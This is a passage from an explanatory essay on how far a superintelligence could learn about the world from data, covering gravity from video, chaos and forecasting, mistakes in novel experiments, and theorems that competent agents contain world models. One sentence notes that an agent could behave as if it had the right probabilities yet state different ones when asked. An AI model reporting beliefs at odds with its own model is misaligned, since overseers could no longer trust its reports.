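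The bound's most important limit is that it covers only the stream being observed. Given the log of the two lamps, the method would soon predict every reading almost perfectly, but this would not help determine whether there is a wire. Given human text, it would become a nearly perfect model of what people write, including their common mistakes.

### What a video of apples leaves out

In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, the computational physicist who writes as titotal grants that a superintelligence would have no trouble with the mathematics and that the first few frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds. It might infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object falling with constant acceleration. After that, each new frame would add very little information, because the earlier frames already predict it.

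Newton's law holds that all masses attract each other, and a webcam can't detect this between apples. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a meter apart, attract each other with a force of

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds, the gravitational pull between the apples would move each one about a billionth of a meter. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force of that pull. The video would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks more like evidence against Newton's law than for it.

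Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 18th century, but he needed a ball of about 160 kg, an extremely sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. Video recorded for other purposes would not show such an experiment.

titotal also lists other theories that fit the video. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might have an unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them down. Newton's theory requires an enormous mass outside the picture, so titotal expects Occam's razor to favor its rivals. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that both of its pictures, an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics made without either Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

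Part of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would find general relativity fairly likely, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be considering the theory. The spaceship even supports this weaker claim. Einstein began from the idea that someone in a closed room can't distinguish gravity from steady acceleration, so a reasoner that noticed this would have one ingredient of general relativity.

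But having a theory on a long list of candidates is different from believing it, and the video contains almost no evidence that would move general relativity up the list. For a falling apple, general relativity's predictions differ from Newton's by far less than the width of a pixel. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with, so he and titotal agree on the principle, but titotal is more convincing about how it applies to the apple.

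titotal adds that no real AI would have so little data. A superintelligence trained on human records would have Cavendish's results and centuries of astronomy, and Kepler found his laws in measurements that Brahe had already made. Nobody knows how many other discoveries are waiting in existing data. Vintage models might eventually give an estimate for past discoveries, but so far they are too weak.

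### Forecasting chaotic systems

Even a reasoner that knew the right laws and had excellent measurements could not predict everything. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the location's past weather.

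If errors double at a constant rate, better measurements extend a forecast by

extra time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days (2 × log₂ 1,000), and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by about 40. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. The real gains would probably be smaller, because errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster than errors at the scale of a storm. Quantum physics also limits how precise any measurement can be.

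In a pinball example from AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 240 million times (5¹²), to the size of the disks.

It is less clear how much this limits what a superintelligence could do. One commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that an unpredictable ball does not prove that a player's skill has a limit. The essay notes that players improve by avoiding the chaos and working on the parts they can predict. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another reader similarly argues that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things.

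*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people can sometimes control a system they can't predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The post also argues that if chaos ruled out superintelligence, it would rule out human planning too, yet humans make plans that work in the same chaotic world. How much greater intelligence would help depends on how much regularity humans have not yet found, and chaos theory alone can't settle that.

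Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact behavior is not, as with climate and weather, and that a superintelligence might still find patterns people have missed. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. However, they consider it an open question how much chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain.

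Chaos limits what can be predicted, but it need not produce false beliefs. A well-calibrated system would correctly give the usual odds of rain for a day next spring.

### Attempting what nobody has tried

The LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* is about practical skill. In replies to readers, its author argues that theoretical knowledge also comes mostly from people trying things and writing down what happened. If a superintelligence attempts something radically new, it will have no record of earlier attempts to learn from, so it will make mistakes. The author finds this alarming rather than comforting, because a system experimenting with physics that nobody else understands could kill everyone by accident.

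One reader replies that existing data contain a great deal of know-how that nobody has extracted, perhaps enough to determine how to do many things no human has done. The gluon formula is a small example from mathematics. The claim is much harder to assess for a new drug or a new kind of reactor.

Another reader expects a sufficiently intelligent system to make almost no mistakes, because it would fit simulations to its data. A simulation can consist of millions of identical parts that all follow the same few rules, so finding those rules takes little data. The system could then simulate molecules from atoms, cells from molecules, and people from cells.

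Physics owes much of its success to rules that are the same everywhere, but those rules don't include the state of any particular thing. A perfect simulator of human cells could not predict how one patient would respond to a drug without data on that patient's cells. The argument also assumes, as the reader acknowledges, that the world has the same structure as the simulation, an assumption we can't test with the log of the two lamps.

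### What capable agents must have learned

A more promising reason to trust a superintelligence is its performance. Perhaps an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must have an accurate model of its environment. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems of this kind.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis or a bet, and receives a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Someone may first intervene in the world, for instance by fixing a variable's value, and the agent knows what the intervention was. If the agent makes the best decision after every such intervention, then in almost every environment its decisions alone are enough to work out which variables cause which, and how strongly.

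The two lamps illustrate the method. Let p be the chance that Y is on after someone sets X to 1 by hand, which is 1 with a wire and 1/2 without one. An observer who does not know p offers the agent an even bet on whether Y will be on. With probability q, someone first sets X to 1. Otherwise, someone switches Y off directly. Y is then on with probability q × p, so a good agent bets on "on" when q × p is above 1/2. The observer raises q gradually from 0. If the agent switches to "on" at q = 0.5, then p = 1 and there is a wire. If it still does not prefer "on" at q = 1, then p is at most 1/2 and there is no wire. The observer can therefore learn whether there is a wire from the choices of any agent that always bets well.

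The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the description of the environment includes all common causes.
- The agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its score. This is true of a bet on the lamps but not of driving a car.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe.

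If the agent makes slightly worse than optimal decisions, the recovered model is only approximate and may omit weak causal links. Even a perfect agent need only have learned about variables that affect its score, directly or through other variables.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do change their situation. Suppose an agent can repeatedly push a stiff door. An observer offers it a choice between two goals for the next 100 pushes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it chose. If it chooses "more than" for every k up to 29 and "at most" from 30 on, the door probably opens on about 30 percent of pushes.

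Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07, and it falls to about 0.007 for goals of about 10,000 steps. For a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005. That is five times the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the condition. Agents that pursue only immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities.

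This theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe them, that every state can be reached from every other, that the rules never change, and that the agent does not choose its actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to environments the agent can only partly observe and to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below 1/2. For random agents the bound is weaker, about 0.12 instead of 0.07 in the example above.

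Real agents fail completely at some goals, which makes the original bound uninformative. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers could still recover the world's rules with a low average error when the agents did well on average at long tasks.

### Why competence has to come first

Both theorems show that an agent competent at certain tasks has learned what those tasks require. They give no reason to trust a system's model in areas where nobody knows how well the system performs. The taxi network trained on shortest routes does not contradict them, because it was not competent at detours. A superintelligence that excelled at engineering would need a good model of materials and forces, but its success would be no evidence that its beliefs about ancient history were true.

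The 2025 theorem assumes that the rules stay the same, so it doesn't cover the one-way bridge. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem proves only that an agent's behavior contains a world model, and doesn't establish whether the agent uses that model or what the agent knows. An agent could behave as if it had the right probabilities and still state different ones when asked.

The theorems also imply limits on training. Richens and Everitt note that if an agent's training data do not identify a causal model, the agent can't learn that model and so can't adapt to all the interventions. So no system, however intelligent, could learn from the imaginary hospital's charts alone what would happen if everyone got the drug.

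Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about general agents in the real world. Training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where existing data are not enough, the agent will have to learn by interacting with its environment, and the speed of that interaction limits how fast it can learn.

### Choosing better experiments

A more intelligent system could need far fewer experiments. Suppose 1,000 equally plausible explanations fit the record, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or 42 years. If every experiment instead rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten months are enough.

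Even a much more intelligent experimenter would need an average of about ten yes-or-no answers to distinguish 1,000 equally likely explanations, because each answer provides at most one bit. The experimenter could still save time by running several experiments at once or designing measurements with more possible results. A measurement with 32 equally likely results provides 5 bits, so two such measurements could distinguish all 1,000 explanations. Some delays would remain, because researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients to recover or die.

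A better reasoner would also think of more possibilities to test. A superintelligence that had read about thousands of other towns might guess that a lane ran behind the bus depot and roughly where it led. It would still need a sensor reading or a driver willing to try the lane to find out whether a car could get through today.
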